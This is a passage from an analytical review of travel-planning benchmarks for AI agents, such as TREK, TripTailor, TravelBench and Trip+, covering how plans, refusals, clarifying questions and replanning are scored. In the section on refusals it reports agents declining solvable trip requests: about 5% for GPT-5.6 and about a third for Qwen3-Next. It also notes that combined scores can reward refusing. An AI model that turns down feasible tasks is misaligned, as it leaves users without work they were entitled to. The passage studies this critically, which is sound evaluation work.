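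GPT-5.6, the best agent, missed unstated needs on 53.7% of the tasks that named a traveller type. Its next-highest failure rate was 13.3%, on travel times. The other 14 agents missed unstated needs on 72% to 91% of tasks. The number of tests per plan partly explains these high rates. An agent that passed each of eight independent tests 91% of the time would pass all eight on only 47% of tasks.

### Do agents know what the table requires?

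The prompt tells agents that the traveller type is a requirement and affects their score. It also tells them that a road trip needs a hire car every day and that a booking itself must meet any accessibility need. Otherwise, agents must work out for themselves which facilities each type needs. They never see the table, but they can see the facilities of every place they find and search for a particular facility.

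Some entries are easy to guess, such as a pet-friendly room for someone with a dog, but few people would guess that a business traveller has to visit an attraction with fast Wi-Fi. Sensible choices can also fail. A museum with ramps and lifts doesn't count as suitable for elderly travellers unless it also has benches or rents out wheelchairs, because the table lists ramps and lifts at attractions only for disabled travellers. Yet the paper's rationale for the elderly category mentions attractions with wheelchair ramps. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence supports the traveller types but not the exact lists, which they chose so that a program could check them.

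Agents may also struggle to find suitable places. An earlier version treated 19 pairs of traveller types as incompatible, such as disabled travellers and nightlife enthusiasts. The researchers dropped those rules after finding thousands of records that suited both types in each pair, and noted that several rules had encoded stereotypes. Even for a typical pair that the old rules allowed, though, only about 5% of records suit both types. If hotels follow that pattern, a list of ten has roughly a 40% chance of including at least one that suits both. Agents get 15 calls per task, so they can't repeat many searches.

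The 53.7% therefore combines poor guesses about travellers, ignorance of the scorer's table and unsuccessful searches. Adding the table to the prompt would show how much of the failure comes from not knowing it, and asking people to guess its entries would show how much of the table is common knowledge. The result also doesn't measure whether agents can recognise a traveller type, because the request states it. Qi and colleagues leave to future work the harder version, in which agents must infer the type from hints such as a grandmother who struggles with stairs.

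This check has a large effect on TREK's main result. About 15% of tasks name no traveller type. If that share also holds for the solvable tasks, GPT-5.6 could have passed at most about 54% of them even with no other mistakes, and it passed 46.2%. Without the check, its pass rate could have been as high as 86%, the share of its plans that met the timing rules. Publishing the pass rate both with and without the check would make the result much easier to interpret.

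### Comparing a plan with a real trip

A test can avoid needing a table of facilities by comparing the agent's plan with a trip someone has already designed. In *TripTailor*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected nearly 4,000 itineraries from online travel agencies and had a language model write a matching request for each. Each request states the traveller's preferences, such as luxury hotels, river cruises, seafood and a moderate pace.

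DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o then compare the agent's plan with the original itinerary, swapping the order to reduce bias towards one position. A smaller model, trained to tell a request's own itinerary from one written for a similar request, gives a separate verdict. The agent's plan succeeds if it passes the rule checks and either verdict favours it.

Models that wrote a plan directly succeeded on fewer than 10% of the 703 test requests. GPT-4o mini succeeded on 16.2% when a program led it through a fixed series of steps. Those steps helped much more with rules than with preferences. GPT-4o mini passed all the rule checks on 63.3% of its plans with the steps, compared with 21.5% for GPT-4o working directly. But the two language-model judges preferred only 15.8% of its plans to the real trip, compared with 12.9% for GPT-4o. All these models are now old, so the scores are weak evidence about current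 agents.

The verdicts are also noisy. When Shen and colleagues compared them with human rankings of 100 plans, people agreed with 61% of the successes the judges reported, and the judges found 90% of the successes people saw. The judges therefore credited agents with about one and a half times as many successes as people did. The comparison is also biased against the agents, because the model wrote each request to describe the real itinerary. TripTailor's check covers more of what travellers care about than TREK's, which may measure the wrong thing, but TREK's is repeatable and more reliable.

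### Proving that a request is impossible

A third of TREK's tasks have no solution. The 267 impossible requests have three causes, with 89 tasks for each:

- The request names a hotel, attraction or type of car that doesn't exist in any of the required cities.
- The trip needs a direct flight that doesn't exist.
- The budget is below the lowest possible cost.

A program can prove the first two by searching the database, because nothing outside it exists in the test. On the live internet, a failed search would prove much less. For the third, the program calculates a cost that no plan can go below and sets the budget at no more than 92% of it. If that cost is $2,000, the budget is between $1,100 and $1,840.

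The Addis Ababa to Fort-de-France request belongs to the second group. The published request doesn't mention direct flights, and the rule against connections comes from the prompt. A real traveller would probably want to hear about a connecting flight, but the test requires a refusal.

An agent must also name the right cause, which the checker recomputes instead of reading from a stored label. A refusal that gives no cause scores zero, because otherwise an agent that gave up early would score as well as one that had searched for the flight and found none. Travellers also need the reason, since a low budget and a missing hotel call for different changes. The prompt lists the three causes, so an agent that blamed the budget every time would be right on a third of these tasks. Nova-2-Lite (28.8%) and Qwen3-Next (23.2%) scored lower.

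GPT-5.6 correctly refused 97.0% of the impossible tasks and solved 46.2% of the solvable ones. One missing flight is enough to justify a refusal, while a plan has to pass every check, including the one for unstated needs. The impossible budgets are also well below the lowest workable cost, so a rough estimate can be enough to rule them out.

Requests made impossible by a combination of constraints would be much harder to detect, because the model must prove that the constraints conflict rather than spot a single decisive obstacle. In the worked day with the tower, museum and gallery, a plan can meet either the €155 budget or the timetable, but not both. TREK has no impossible requests of this kind, though Qi and colleagues suggest adding opening-hour conflicts in future. The 97.0% therefore shows only that GPT-5.6 can spot a single decisive obstacle.

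### Keeping refusals out of the planning score

Qi and colleagues report the two rates separately. The counts below, worked out from their published percentages, show what a combined rate would hide:

| Agent | Solvable tasks passed, of 533 | Impossible tasks passed, of 267 | Combined rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 246 | 259 | 63.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 26 | 243 | 33.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 56 | 202 | 32.3% |
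| Nova-Pro | 0 | 160 | 20.0% |
| Always refuses and blames the budget | 0 | 89 | 11.1% |

DeepSeek would rank above GPT-OSS-120B despite producing fewer than half as many correct plans, and Nova-Pro would score 20% without producing any.

Rewarding refusals also creates an incentive to refuse too often, so a test should report how many solvable requests an agent turns down. TREK's tables contain enough data to estimate this. GPT-5.6 misjudged whether a trip was possible on about 35 of the 800 tasks (4.4%). Eight of those tasks were impossible. In the other 27 or so, about 5% of those that were solvable, it refused or returned no usable plan. The same calculation for Qwen3-Next gives about a third.

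Those 27 tasks may explain several of GPT-5.6's other failures. It failed the checks for invented items, budget and opening hours on 5.1% to 5.4% of the solvable tasks, or 27 to 29 tasks. An empty plan presumably fails all three checks. If so, GPT-5.6 almost never invented a hotel or overspent when it wrote a plan.

In TravelBench, Cheng and colleagues combine the two kinds of score by averaging an agent's results on three sets of requests: 500 that it can answer alone, 500 that need a conversation and 100 that it should decline. Kimi-K2-0925 scores 68.5 overall and GPT-4.1 scores 57.2, although GPT-4.1 did better on both sets of answerable requests. Kimi leads because it declined 94% of the unsolvable requests, while GPT-4.1 declined 35%. An agent that declined everything would get full marks on that set and about 33 overall.

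TravelBench also defines "unsolvable" more broadly. A request counts as unsolvable if the agent lacks a suitable tool or essential information, or if the user's intent is unclear. For example, a request for live traffic conditions is unsolvable because none of the ten tools provides them. The agent only has to output a fixed tag in its first response and doesn't need to give a reason.

Models seem to recognise an impossible request more reliably when they are asked directly whether it can be solved. Cheng and colleagues kept a request in this group only if GPT-5.1, Qwen-Plus and the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B all labelled it unsolvable. When the same models received these requests as agents, they declined only 80%, 84% and 52% of them, respectively. Part of the drop is a selection effect, because the filter removed any request that one of the models had failed to label unsolvable. But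 an agent set up to solve problems may also be less likely to notice when it can't solve one.

### When to ask a question

Cheng and colleagues used models' behaviour to decide which requests need a conversation. They ran GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash three times each on every solvable request. A request went into the conversation group if the models asked a question in all six runs, and into the other group if they answered without asking one in at least four. A request that most people would want clarified could end up in the second group because these two models tended to guess.

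GPT-4.1 plays the user in each conversation, working from a profile that the agent can't see. The profile combines preferences adapted from real map-service data with invented details such as family structure. Gemini 3 Flash then grades the conversation from 1 to 5 on reasoning, use of information, presentation and the quality of the agent's questions. The average grade is converted to a score out of 100, so a 4 becomes 75. The score then falls in proportion to the share of invalid tool calls. DeepSeek V3.2 did best, with 82.8 on conversations and 83.3 on the other solvable requests. MiniMax-M2's conversation score dropped from 78.4 to 66.8 because about 15% of its calls were invalid.

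Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Trip+*, check more of the conversation by rule. Their test has 153 conversations with 570 user messages, set in 40 Chinese cities. At each turn, the agent has to choose between writing a plan, asking for clarification and reporting that no solution exists. The test keeps a hidden list of the requirements that apply at that point:

current requirements = (previous requirements + new ones) − those the traveller has changed or cancelled

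This makes it possible to score how an agent handles conflicting constraints. If the travellers in the worked day raised their budget to €156 after the agent pointed out the conflict, the new budget would replace the old one on the list. The next plan would have to satisfy the new budget and all their other requests.

Gemini 3.1 Pro produced the best plans of the 18 models. In conversations with unclear or conflicting requests, it chose the right kind of response 77% of the time on the turn that called for a question. After the traveller answered, its revised plans scored only 0.72 out of 1 for making the requested change. It did worse in longer conversations with many accumulated requirements, where that score fell to 0.41 after an ambiguous third message.

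Trip+ checks whether the agent asks a question but not whether the question is useful. An agent that asked about breakfast when the dates were missing would apparently pass. Most turns call for a plan, so an agent that rarely asked questions could still have a high overall accuracy. Trip+ measures plan quality only on turns where the model correctly chose to write a plan, which makes the scores hard to compare between models. One Qwen model chose the right kind of response on only 34% of turns, compared with 90% for Gemma-4-31B, yet their average plan quality was almost the same.

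### Replanning after a disruption

Other conversations in Trip+ introduce bad weather, a closure or heavy traffic after the agent has written a plan. The agent has to change the affected parts and keep the rest. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right kind of response on 90% of these turns, but scored only 0.60 for adapting to the new conditions and 0.77 for keeping earlier requirements.

A small disruption can affect the whole day. If the gallery in the worked example cancelled its 15:00 entry, no order of the three visits would work. The agent would then have to tell the travellers that they couldn't make all three visits that day, and perhaps ask which one they would give up.

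TripTide and RETAIL also test replanning, but according to the comparison by Chen and colleagues, neither fully checks whether an agent keeps earlier requirements while adding new ones. Without that check, a test could miss an agent that deals with a closed museum by writing a new trip that ignores the family's budget.

### Planning for several people

GroupTravelBench, which shares some authors with TravelBench, tests planning for several people. Group trips raise the question of what counts as a correct plan when the travellers disagree. If one person wants a slow morning and another wants the 08:00 entry to a museum, a checker needs a rule about fairness to choose between them. MemoryArena avoids most of this problem by having travellers join one at a time, with requests that a program can compare with the earlier plans. In Trip+, some profiles describe a three-generation family or a group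 of friends, but each profile represents the whole party.

### Simulated travellers and model judges

Simulated conversations are faster and cheaper to collect than real ones and easier to repeat, but the results depend on the models that play the user and grade the answers. In TravelBench, grading the same conversations again changed the average score by about 0.01 points, while running the agents again changed it by 0.2 to 0.8 points.

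Consistent grades aren't necessarily correct. On the five-point scale, the judge's grades for conversations differed from people's by 0.52 points on average, about as much as people's grades differed from one another (0.48), which is good agreement for a subjective task. But half a point on this scale equals 12.5 points out of 100, and averaging over many conversations removes the error only if the judge doesn't systematically favour some models. Cheng and colleagues warn that scores are directly comparable only under the same judge. If the judging model became unavailable, researchers would have to grade every agent again with a different judge to add a new one.

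Trip+ keeps more of its scoring repeatable by writing the traveller's messages in advance and checking the plan against the hidden requirements. But a prewritten reply may not fit the question the agent asked, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic messages lack the noise of real conversation.

Trip+ relies more on models to estimate how a trip would feel. Four models grade each activity from the traveller's point of view for things like fatigue and comfort, and the test takes the median. All 18 agents scored between 0.48 and 0.52 on this measure, although their feasibility scores ranged from 0.43 to 0.88. The agent with the least feasible plans had the fourth-highest experience score. Either the agents' trips are about equally tiring, or the simulated travellers' grades don't capture the differences.

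The rules about pace have a similar problem. For someone who wants a relaxed trip, a plan with three attractions a day earns full marks, one with four earns half and one with five earns none. Other rules limit the length of the day and require rest. Agents see the traveller's preference but not these thresholds. In the analysis, 99% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's otherwise valid plans had a pacing problem. A fault this common does little to separate good plans from bad ones, though agents may well pack too much into a day. Chen and colleagues describe the thresholds as design choices and suggest calibrating them with post-trip surveys of travellers.
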